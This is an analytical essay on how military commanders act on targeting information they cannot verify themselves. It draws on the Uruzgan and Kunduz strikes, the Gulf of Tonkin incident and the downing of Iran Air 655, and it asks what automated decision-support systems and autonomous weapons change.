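# Commanders and information they cannot verify: the problem before and after autonomous systems

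## What a commander knows and what counts as checking it

Military commanders decide what to attack using information supplied by other people and machines. A commander hears a voice on the radio, reads a summary or looks at a symbol on a map display, and can seldom go and see the target in person. Verification means checking before an attack that the target is what the attacker believes it to be, and the law of armed conflict requires it as far as circumstances allow. The difficulty of verifying targets is much older than computers, but parts of it may be new, because software now does much of the gathering and sorting of information and some weapons select targets themselves.

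An American strike in Afghanistan in 2010 hit civilians by mistake, although it involved very little automation. On 21 February, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were driving through Uruzgan province while a US special forces team and its Afghan partners were operating in the village of Khod. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the team on the ground tracked the convoy for more than four hours, trying to determine whether it was friend or foe. Helicopters then fired missiles and rockets into it. The official summary carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service, says the Americans had mistaken the vehicles for an insurgent convoy. The decision had rested with one man, the ground force commander near Khod, and an air controller on the ground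 relayed to him what the drone's camera showed.

### From the event to the decision

Information of this kind goes through several steps before it reaches the commander. A sensor or an observer detects an event, an analyst describes it in words, and the description goes into a log, a database or a display. Staff officers then summarize these records in a briefing, and the commander decides. Each step can remove some of the detail, hide the age of the information, or leave out the doubt that came with it.

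In Uruzgan, information was lost first at the camera. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a scholar's reconstruction that cites the Army's investigation by page, describes an infra-red picture with a narrow field of view. The unit in Florida doubled the number of people watching, but they all saw the same small picture. At 0534 the gunship left because it was short of fuel, and the Predator was the only aircraft still watching. The Predator's sensor operator remarked that the passengers all had a cold spot on the chest, and the pilot said that men in the area had started wrapping things in their clothes so that nobody could identify them.

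The screeners typed descriptions of this picture into a chat window that the drone crew could read. They called a possible weapon at 0534, at least one child at 0536 and two children at 0538. The crew had not seen any children and said so heatedly among themselves, and the pilot asked why the screener hadn't written "possible child". He then radioed the air controller that the screeners were calling a possible rifle and "two possible children". He later told the investigators that he said "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's call. The practice is defensible, but here he attributed the crew's doubt to the screeners, who had expressed none about the children, and the controller could not tell whose doubt it was.

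A record can go out of date without showing it. At 0536, the special forces operations centre at Kandahar logged a positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons, then logged nothing for two hours. An officer who checked the log at 0730 would have seen no sign that the screeners had since reported a second child. Databases have the same weakness over longer periods, since an entry looks equally reliable on the screen whether somebody confirmed it last week or ten years ago.

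The label on the request also changed as it was passed on. The ground commander asked for an "AirTIC", an informal special forces term for bringing aircraft overhead as a precaution. The request went through Kandahar to a helicopter base, where by 0601 the duty officer had logged it as a "TIC", short for troops in contact. Without the prefix, the term meant that soldiers were exchanging fire, when in fact nobody was shooting. Geographical Imaginations quotes an Air Force general explaining that the people who supply air support do not decide whether such a call is real. Shortly after take-off, the helicopter team's lieutenant was describing two or three trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban manoeuvring on the troops.

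So as the story travelled, people kept treating the presence of children as doubtful but stopped doubting the emergency. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the drone crew's inaccurate reporting. He also blamed the command posts, which he said never gave the commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were no threat (CTV News, *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*). His report said the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). That is a little hard to reconcile with the radio call about two possible children. If both accounts are right, the report of possible children reached the controller but had been discounted by the time the commander decided.

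### Taking someone's word for it

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains why trusting nobody would have been the wrong rule for the commander. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because someone or something else vouches for it, without being able to check the grounds. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. B may not have made the inquiry that supports p, may lack the competence to make it, may be unable to judge A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that B can still be rational, because a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how a given number in it was obtained.

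Two features of the formula matter for a commander. First, B's reasons concern A, so they add nothing to the case for p itself. If A has watched the convoy and tells B, and B tells C, all three beliefs still rest on A's observation alone. Second, the chain has to end with a person who holds the evidence, but in Uruzgan it began to loop. After the screeners reported another weapon, the pilot told his crew that he would make his radio call and then look over at the chat window, where the screeners would have written the same thing. The screeners were supposed to supply the identification, but he was now using them to confirm his own.

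Hardwig also considers the obvious remedy of checking one expert, A, by asking another, C. B then relies on C's reasons for relying on A. This may well improve B's position, but B now depends on C as well as A. A commander is in the same position as B when a staff officer vouches for an analyst.

Hardwig's argument about laymen and scientists carries over only partly to a battlefield. His experts earn deference through long, systematic inquiry. A drone crew has training and practice, but it had been studying this particular convoy for only a few hours. Hardwig allows the layman to refuse deference when the expert has a stake in the answer. The crew's talk that morning, which looked forward to a strike, would have been a fair reason to discount its reading, but the commander was not on the intercom to hear it. When experts disagree, Hardwig's layman should suspend belief or settle the matter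 on grounds that he admits are not rational. That requires knowing of the disagreement, and the phrase "two possible children" concealed one. Suspending belief is also still a decision for a commander, because waiting exposes his own troops if the report of an attack is true.

### The claim, the source and the process

A commander who cannot see the target can still separately check a report's claim, its source and the process that produced it. To check the claim, someone looks again at the vehicle and counts the children. To check the source, the commander asks whether the observer or instrument is competent, honest and well placed. To check the process, the commander asks how the report was produced and how often reports produced that way turn out to be false.

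Doctrine covers the claim and the source with some care. NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, defines positive identification as recognition from observation and analysis that gives "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective. Intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, which the manual calls quality control. Operations staff examine the accuracy and credibility of the sources as part of what it calls target validation. Both definitions deal with one target at a time. Knowing the source is harder in practice. McHale, the investigating general, asked one of the video analysts which company she worked for after learning in an interview that she was a civilian contractor, as the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported from the transcript. If the general found that out only afterwards, a commander listening to a relayed radio call at dawn is unlikely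 to have known it.

The process can fail even when the claim and its source both look sound. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a normally reliable data feed shows a warning that civilians are walking past it. An enemy has taken over the feed and invented the warning, but by coincidence real civilians are walking past at that moment. The warning passes the checks on claim and source, because it is true and the feed has a good record. But the soldier would have believed it even if the street had been empty, and the feed's next warning may be false. Only someone who examined the feed itself would find the fault.

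An American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the data and intelligence that the strike team had used. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he found no violation of the law of war and no individual negligence that reached the criminal level, but an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said thought it reasonable for the team to be interested in the aid worker's white Toyota, because intelligence linked it to particular locations. The team had no intelligence from the ground to check this against and was following several other threats at once, and confirmation bias contributed to the error. An inquiry that looked only for a false report or a bad source would have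 missed most of these problems.

### Planned targets and targets that appear

How thoroughly a target is checked depends heavily on its category. A deliberate target is one that planners choose and prepare in advance. NATO requires such targets to pass quality control and validation before they go on a target list. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become reachable, too late for this process, typically within the current 24 hours. The distinction is based on timing rather than mobility, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. American joint doctrine used to call the two categories "planned" and "immediate", according to the revision notes in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*. Planners may also prepare an attack in full but leave its timing open, so that the target is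 deliberate and the execution dynamic.

Lawyers, analysts and a board review a deliberate target, but the facts may change between their review and the strike. When a target appears during operations, the information is fresh but few people are available to question it. NATO also recognises engagements too immediate for either procedure, and its manual states that nothing in it limits self-defence.

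That last exemption mattered a great deal in Uruzgan. The air controller told McHale that he would have had to refuse an order to clear the helicopters to attack a senior Taliban figure without approval from above. An "imminent threat" to the troops needed no such approval, and he was content to proceed on that basis. Military lawyers were available at Kandahar and Bagram, but the officers on night duty never contacted them. At Kandahar the captain in charge had been in the post for three weeks, the more senior officers were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. The vehicles had been under observation for hours, so there was time to check, but the "imminent threat" label meant that nobody was obliged to.

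### Where the machine sits

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information and may recommend targets, while a person decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used in the third phase. Decision-support systems can be used in all four, though Blanchard and Bruun think that using them to set objectives is still more an aspiration than a practice.

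A decision-support system takes over some of the work of the analyst, the display or the briefing officer in the chain from event to commander. If it wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter, harm follows only when somebody believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call this risk indirect, and say that controlling it depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. The need for a person to act is only limited reassurance, because that person may depend on the same chain for information. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan were at the end of the chain, and almost everything they knew about the convoy at take-off had come through it.

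An autonomous weapon connects the sensor directly to the attack, so a false identification leads to harm unless something interrupts it. It also changes what the commander has to verify. People decide beforehand which types of target to attack, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. The commander who activates it therefore needs a well-founded belief that anything matching the target profile, in a given area and during given hours, will be a lawful target, rather than a belief about a particular truck. He may never see the objects this belief covers. Some versions of this problem are old, since landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons even though they contain no artificial intelligence.

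The American Patriot air-defence missile can belong to either category, depending on a setting and on the orders in force. It has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself.

### What a second check is worth

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, states how far a report ought to move a belief. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. For any number of reports,

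posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of receiving it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Multiplying the odds by the ratio for each report in turn is valid only if the reports' errors are independent, meaning that, given the true state of the target, an error in one report does not make an error in the next more likely.

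The rule is useful even without numbers. When the people in the Uruzgan convoy got out to pray at dawn, the drone crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. Devout civilians also pray at dawn, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the observation should not have changed the crew's assessment. Devitt describes the opposite mistake, in which a soldier concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him, although the organisation treats fighters too. The crew also broke the rule by counting both a visible rifle and the absence of one as signs of hostility, on the grounds that absence suggested concealment. If seeing a weapon raises the odds that a group is hostile, then a proper search that finds none has to lower them, if only slightly.

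Most of the practical difficulty lies in meeting the independence condition. Independent corroboration means support from a second source that would not be wrong for the same reason as the first. An invented example shows how much it can help. A target list holds 1,000 sites that were all once military, but 100 have since become civilian. The odds that a randomly chosen site is civilian are 100:900, or 1:9. Staff run a check that catches 80 percent of the changes and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. It removes 80 sites and misses 20. The check returns "still military" for one in five civilian sites and every military site, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for "civilian" and lowers the odds that a site is civilian from 1:9 to 1:45.

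A second check of equal quality catches 80 percent of the remaining 20 errors and leaves 4, provided it is independent of the first. If both checks use the same database, the second repeats the first's answers and leaves all 20. Its likelihood ratio given the first result is then 1, meaning it adds no evidence.

| Checks on the list | Civilian sites still listed | Civilian to military sites |
|---|---|---|
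| None | 100 | 1 to 9 |
| One | 20 | 1 to 45 |
| Two, independent | 4 | 1 to 225 |
| Two, reading the same database | 20 | 1 to 45 |

A commander who hears that two checks have cleared the list will probably assume that the third row applies. If the fourth row applies instead, five times as many civilian sites remain as he thinks, and he may not learn this from the briefing. Real cases usually fall between the two. Suppose that 10 of the 20 misses have a cause that both checks share, such as satellite pictures taken on the same date, and that the second check catches four in five of the others. Then 12 civilian sites remain. A check that also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 military sites takes 45 valid targets off the list along with the 80 civilian sites, and somebody has to separate the two.

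By this measure, the Uruzgan commander had less confirmation than it must have seemed. The crew's radio calls and the log at Kandahar both relied on one camera, and the log entry credited the identification to the drone's feed. He also had information from Afghan soldiers with the team, who said that nobody came down from there at night with lights on, and that vehicles had come to reinforce the village in that way before. Intercepted communications, which were independent of the camera, described insurgents massing to attack. But as the Los Angeles Times summarised them, they showed only that fighters were gathering somewhere in the area, not that any were in these three vehicles.

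A commander who cannot verify the facts can still reasonably ask for a test of the check, because without one the likelihood ratio is a guess. The 80 percent figure describes a process, so someone can establish it without the commander seeing a site, by running the check on places whose status is already known and counting the misses.

Whether automation leaves a commander better or worse off depends on how its errors compare with those of people doing the same work. The invented list can illustrate three possible differences. The machine may add new errors by listing sites that no human analyst would have listed. It may multiply old errors, since a list of 10,000 sites with the same share of changes and the same single check leaves 200 civilian sites where there used to be 20. It may also remove errors, for instance by comparing every entry with recent pictures, which no staff has the hours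 to do, and so catching 95 changes in 100. One system may well do all three at once.

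## Reports from subordinates and informants

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz devoted a short chapter of *On War*, which he was writing in the 1820s, to information, by which he meant everything an army knows about the enemy and his country. He wrote that much of it is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. He dismissed the usual advice to trust only information that is certain as a "miserable book comfort" and told officers to rely on probability and their knowledge of people.

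Clausewitz thought an inexperienced officer was worse off when reports agreed than when they contradicted each other, because contradictions would make him examine them. When each report supports and embellishes the one before, he eventually acts in haste on a picture that turns out to be false throughout. Clausewitz blamed fear for much of this, since frightened men exaggerate and everyone believes bad news more readily than good. Fear also gives many observers the same reason to be wrong, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

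His remedy was for commanders to hold firmly to their own convictions in moments of alarm. Those who are not naturally cheerful should deliberately lean towards hope. This is decent advice against panic, but it does little for a commander who is already convinced of something false.

### The directed telescope

In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld described a more practical remedy called the "directed telescope". This is a commander's own means of bypassing the reporting chain to observe any part of the army or the enemy he chooses. Griffin's *The Directed Telescope* (1985), a study for the US Army's staff college, adopted the term and traced the practice from Alexander the Great's young staff officers to the liaison officers of the Second World War.

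Napoleon is the best-known example of a commander who sent out his own observers. He relied on routine reports like any other commander, but he often found them short of detail, and they were sometimes thoroughly biased about leadership and morale. He therefore kept a group of trusted aides outside the normal chain of command. One of them, Lebrun, had orders to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery, stores and hospitals, and even the rumours going round. According to Griffin, Napoleon used such visits partly to verify what his subordinates had told him.

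The commander still has to trust the aide's report. But an aide who counts the guns himself is unlikely to repeat the corps commander's mistake, and he is not reporting on his own performance. These advantages disappear if the aide merely asks the corps commander how many guns there are. The aide also sees only the places where the commander thinks to send him.

Reports can be wrong even when the people sending them aren't afraid. An officer who cuts two pages to two lines tends to drop the qualifications, because his superior asked for the finding. A subordinate who knows what his superior hopes to hear has a reason to report it. Several offices may repeat a single observation, as they did with the Predator's picture in Uruzgan. An informant may lie for money, because of a feud or on behalf of the enemy, and will probably repeat the lie if asked again.

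### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

Most of these faults appeared on the night of 4 August 1964. Two days earlier, North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats as beyond doubt. Now the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, this time in the dark. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the second attack never happened. He worked from 122 intelligence reports and translations, most of which the official version had never used.

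The trouble began at 6.15 p.m. local time on 4 August, when a US Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam sent an emergency alert about a possible naval operation against the destroyers that night. It had intercepted part of a message telling North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations". That part named no target, and the Vietnamese term can also mean a march or a voyage. A US Navy listening post at San Miguel in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling. San Miguel saw nothing urgent in it and sent its version at a lower priority, so that version appeared about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

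Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the Maddox, did not know that the report of a planned attack was the Marines' interpretation. The Marines at Phu Bai had written that the attack was "possibly" against the patrol. Herrick told his superiors, without that qualifier, that he had information indicating an imminent attack.

The ships' instruments then seemed to confirm it. At 9.34 p.m. the Maddox's radar showed what looked like a single boat, 9,800 yards away and closing at nearly 40 knots. At 6,200 yards it appeared to turn, and the team in the ship's combat information centre took this for the end of a torpedo run, although North Vietnamese boats were supposed to launch from under 1,000 yards. The sonar operator heard a spike of noise and did not report it as a torpedo, but the team in the centre decided that it was one.

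Both destroyers swerved to avoid torpedoes, and each time their rudders reflected the noise of their own propellers, which sounded like another torpedo. The crews came to believe they had dodged more than two dozen. The Turner Joy fired over 300 rounds at radar contacts that appeared for a few sweeps and vanished, but its sonar never detected a torpedo. Pilots flew to the positions the Maddox gave them, dropped flares and found no boats.

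Herrick worked out what had happened to the sonar. Within an hour of the end of the shooting, he reported that the "entire action leaves many doubts except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning" and that the Maddox had never positively identified a boat. He proposed a thorough air search for wreckage in the morning, which would have been a kind of directed telescope. But by 2 p.m. in Washington, less than three hours after the shooting stopped, President Johnson had approved an air strike on North Vietnamese naval bases for 7 a.m. Gulf time, which left very little daylight for a search.

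Johnson still wanted verification. Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, telephoned the Pentagon at about 2 p.m. to say that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes looked doubtful. Half an hour later the NSA issued a translation of a North Vietnamese message which said that "we had sacrificed two ships" and that the rest were unharmed. Officials read it as the enemy's own account of the battle. Just before 5 p.m., Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs concluded that the attack had taken place and listed five reasons:

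- a searchlight had lit up the Turner Joy during the firing;
- one of the destroyers had seen a patrol boat's cockpit lights;
- a North Vietnamese boat had shot at two American aircraft;
- North Vietnam had announced the loss of two boats;
- Admiral Sharp had determined that there was an attack.

The reports about the aircraft and the lost boats came from the same NSA translation, so they were a single piece of evidence. Sharp's determination was a judgment about the existing evidence and added none. That leaves two disputed sightings and one intercepted message. In Hanyok's view, officials treated the intercepts as proof that let them explain away everything else.

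The translation was badly wrong. San Miguel had first translated the key phrase as the sacrifice of "two comrades", and Hanyok could not find out why the NSA changed comrades to ships. The original Vietnamese text is missing, so nobody can check the wording directly. The NSA had also merged two separate messages. The North Vietnamese had completed the first barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, and by then it had been encrypted and relayed at least once. Hanyok therefore thinks somebody wrote it at or before the start of the supposed battle. Its contents fit the losses of 2 August much better than any from that battle.

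A watch team of probably fewer than ten people translated the message, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours with inexperienced linguists. They were unsure whether the message referred to that night. They decided that it did because its time coincided with the reported attack, and one linguist remembered the decision as a kind of coin toss. So the analysts used the destroyers' report to interpret the message, and the NSA then cited the message as confirming that report. The Predator pilot in Uruzgan and the screeners he communicated with by chat produced similar circular confirmation, but in 1964 the process involved the White House.

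The evidence against an attack was mostly the absence of signals. On 2 August, American listening posts had picked up North Vietnamese orders, tracking reports and conversations between boats. On 4 August they picked up none of these, and no radar emissions from attacking boats. Since the same posts had heard a real attack two days earlier, hearing nothing was much less likely if a second attack was under way than if it wasn't, and should have lowered the odds of one considerably. Just as Herrick was opening fire, the listening post at Phu Bai reported a salvage operation in which a tug was taking two torpedo boats in tow, including one named in the original warning. Any attacking boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour to reach the place where the radar found them.

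Very little of this reached the people making the decisions. Hanyok found that the NSA's summaries and its final report left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts. The chronology that the agency finished in October 1964 used six of 59 reports, and all six made North Vietnam look aggressive. He thinks the people responsible wanted to support the Navy's claim, but he does not describe a conspiracy. Doubters elsewhere in the government kept quiet too. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled being told to give only the facts, without elaborating on the nature of the evidence, because Johnson disliked uncertainty.

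Hanyok's study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001, and the agency released it in 2005 after a researcher's request and press attention, according to the National Security Archive. McNamara had maintained in his memoirs that the evidence for an attack was convincing. Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) identifies a critic inside the NSA, Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, who set out to refute some of the study's statements. Yet Giles's paper, the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), called the case that no attack took place "even more convincing" than earlier ones, so the dispute within the agency was apparently about other matters.

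### Kunduz, 4 September 2009

In the Gulf of Tonkin, officials preferred an intercepted message to the doubts of the man on the scene. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base at Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, instead relied on a man who claimed to know the scene and expressed no doubt. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers on 3 September 2009, killed one of the drivers and got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from Klein's base. They then enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel.

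An informant telephoned the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m. An aircraft found the two tankers at 12.15 a.m., and Klein saw them on its video, along with several other vehicles and a large number of people. Fifteen minutes later the informant gave a description that matched the video, reporting that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there.

The informant's report matched the thermal camera footage on the trucks, the people and the siphoning. This was some evidence that the informant knew what was going on at the river. It was hardly evidence that everybody there was an insurgent, which was the claim the decision depended on and for which Klein had only the informant's word. The German prosecutor later noted that the Taliban dressed like civilians, so the pilots could not have helped to tell them apart.

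Klein had at least seven calls put through to the informant, and each time the answer was that only insurgents were present. The calls went through an interpreter and a captain, who carried Klein's questions out of the command post and brought the answers back. Asking again had some use, because villagers might have arrived between calls. But if the informant was lying, or mistaken about who the people were, the later answers would be wrong for the same reason as the first.

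At 12.48 a.m. the aircraft left because it was short of fuel. When Klein's staff sergeant asked for a replacement, headquarters said it would send one only for "troops in contact". At about 1 a.m. Klein declared troops in contact, although his soldiers had not met the enemy. The people sending aircraft had to take his word, just as he was taking the informant's. In Uruzgan a few months later, the same label instead arose because somebody misread an abbreviation.

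Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10 a.m. The pilots suggested a "show of force", a low pass over the tankers to scatter the people on the ground, but Klein refused. They recommended heavier bombs, and he chose the smallest available, with delayed fuses to limit the effect. At 1.49 a.m. the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs. Two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight, were among the dead.

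The low pass would have given the villagers a chance to leave, whatever the informant had said about them, though it would not have shown Klein who was a fighter. The prosecutor thought a warning could have defeated the legitimate aim of killing the Taliban. This is true, and it made Klein's choice depend even more on the informant being right.

Nobody has established how many people died, so it is unclear how wrong the informant was. The fire burned many of the bodies beyond recognition, and local people removed the dead within hours.

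| Who counted | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan presidential commission | 99 | 30 |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | 109 names listed | 74 |
| German federal prosecutor | about 50, including the injured | significantly fewer than the Taliban |
| Reports reviewed by the German parliament's inquiry | 14 to 142 | 14 to 113 |

Germany paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people. Even on the lowest figures, the informant's statement that no civilians were there was false. He may have lied, or he may have counted villagers helping the Taliban as Taliban. Hanan alleged that the informant had not been at the sandbank, but a German appeal court found that Hanan had offered no suitable evidence for this and never tested the allegation.

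### What the prosecutor and the courts decided

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal investigation of Klein and his staff sergeant in April 2010. For a war crime of this kind, German law required Klein to have been certain of causing excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed his account that he expected none. The others in the command post had assumed the same, and the informant had been reliable a few days before. The site was in an insurgent stronghold at least 850 metres from the nearest village, and it was the middle of the night during Ramadan. Hanan argued that Ramadan made civilians more likely to be there, because many people would have been up and about.

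The prosecutor also considered ordinary murder and found that the strike met the elements of the offence but was excused because it was lawful under the law of armed conflict. In his view, Klein had no reason to suspect that civilians were there and no time for further reconnaissance. He added that several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. Like the reasonable commander test, this reasoning starts from what Klein could know before the strike. The prosecutor gave no weight to breaches of the international force's rules of engagement because those rules were stricter than the law.

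The German parliament's inquiry did take the rules of engagement into account, and it reached a harsher conclusion in 2011. It found that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated the rules. It judged, from the information it had, that the strike was disproportionate and that he should not have ordered it, but it called his decision comprehensible because he had acted to the best of his knowledge. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a civil claim by Hanan and another relative. It accepted that Klein had taken all feasible precautions and could not have foreseen that civilians were present.

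Hanan's complaint to the European Court of Human Rights challenged the investigation and did not ask the court to rule on the killing of his sons. In February 2021 a majority held that Germany's duty to investigate the deaths brought the matter within the court's jurisdiction. Three judges disagreed about jurisdiction, but all 17 found that the investigation had met the requirements of the right to life. The court criticised Klein's part in visits and interviews on the first two days, because his own responsibility was at issue. It accepted that the prosecutor had not needed to question the pilots or the villagers, because the prosecutor's decision depended on what Klein had believed.

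The judges found that the German authorities had thoroughly established the facts of Klein's decision, including how he verified the target. They did not decide whether he had verified it well enough. The constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2021) likewise noted that the court had not ruled on the legality of the airstrike. Hanan's supporters at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) stressed the part he had won. Their *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility in the Kunduz* (2021) called the ruling significant for military operations abroad because it bound Germany to investigate to the standards of the human rights convention.

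### Questions, records and penalties

Unlike a radar screen, a human source can answer questions about how he knows something and withdraw it if he was wrong, and Herrick did both within hours. Questioning therefore worked well in the Gulf of Tonkin until Washington had to choose between his answers and a translated message. Doubt about the wording of that message reached the president but made no difference. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that his experts had told him the sacrificed "comrades" could mean two boats or two men.

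Klein also used this advantage, but he kept asking the same question. He would have learned more by asking how the informant could tell a villager from a fighter in the dark than by getting another assurance that there were no villagers. An honest informant might have admitted that he was guessing, and a liar would have had to invent details that Klein could check against the video.

A source's record is useful when it is long and covers the same kind of claim as the one being judged. The Kunduz informant had given reliable information a few days before, which is a reason to listen to him, but his record at telling civilians from insurgents at night may have been much thinner. Phu Bai had helped to give good warning on 2 August, but on 3 August it mistook another salvage effort for a gathering of enemy boats. Anyone who knew only about the success would have trusted the next warning too much.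 Such records can also be hard to keep up to date. After Kunduz, counts of the civilian dead differed by a factor of eight.

The threat of punishment deters lies better than it deters honest mistakes. The NSA's linguists were tired and unsure, and a penalty for error would not have improved their Vietnamese. A foreign army can do little to discipline a village informant, and its usual sanction is presumably to stop paying or calling him. In Washington, officials who doubted the second attack had an incentive to keep quiet, because they expected the president's displeasure if they spoke up. Klein faced a criminal investigation and a parliamentary inquiry over the strike. He was later promoted to brigadier general, which added to local people's disappointment, according to the ECCHR's *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*.

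## Sensors, displays and warning systems

A commander who relies on a radar instead of an informant need not worry about bribes or grudges, but he seldom sees what the radar measured. The radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, a numbered object with a course, a speed and often an altitude. A second device, identification friend or foe (IFF), sends a coded radio question to the aircraft and records the reply from its transponder. An operator or a program then gives the track an identity, and a symbol appears on a screen. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot air-defence system shows its crew the computers' conclusions as icons. Somebody reads the icon and says "F-14" into a headset, and the commander may get no other information.

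A sensor error is a wrong measurement. An interface error occurs when the measurement is right but the equipment between the sensor and the person attaches it to the wrong object, labels it wrongly or leaves it off the screen. An interpretation error occurs when a person misreads a correct display or draws the wrong conclusion from it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ; a more accurate radar, for example, would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655.

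### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system, the most advanced in the US Navy, recorded radar measurements and many of the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could therefore compare the recordings with the crew's memories. Their findings are in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

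The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 6.47 a.m. GMT, 27 minutes late. Iran's air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's radar picked up the Airbus 47 miles away. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", so the crew was treating it as hostile before anyone had evidence of what it was.

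About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code on his IFF device. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and intelligence had linked this particular code to Iranian F-14s. The Airbus had no Mode II transponder. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the device's range setting had to be moved by hand, and he left it at the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so a reply from the airfield could appear to come from the airliner.

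The supervisor announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was possibly an F-14, and another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. The Aegis records contain no Mode II reply from the aircraft.

Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and that the crew ignored hard data such as its size. The investigation contradicts both points. A person attached the label, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The equipment still contributed, because the range setting made it easy to apply the F-14 label by mistake, and the crew then turned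 that interface error into a firm identification.

The reported descent is harder to explain. The Airbus climbed steadily from take-off, reaching about 11,000 feet at 15 miles from the ship and 12,950 feet when the Vincennes fired at a range of 10 miles. In the last half minute before the decision to fire, the petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers was reporting that the aircraft was losing height, although the readout in front of him showed it climbing.

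Navy medical officers thought that stress and fatigue had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also suggested that he might have confused range with altitude, or read out falling ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Several of the crew remembered a height of 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get it out of his mind. On the tapes, the aircraft passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell toward the sea.

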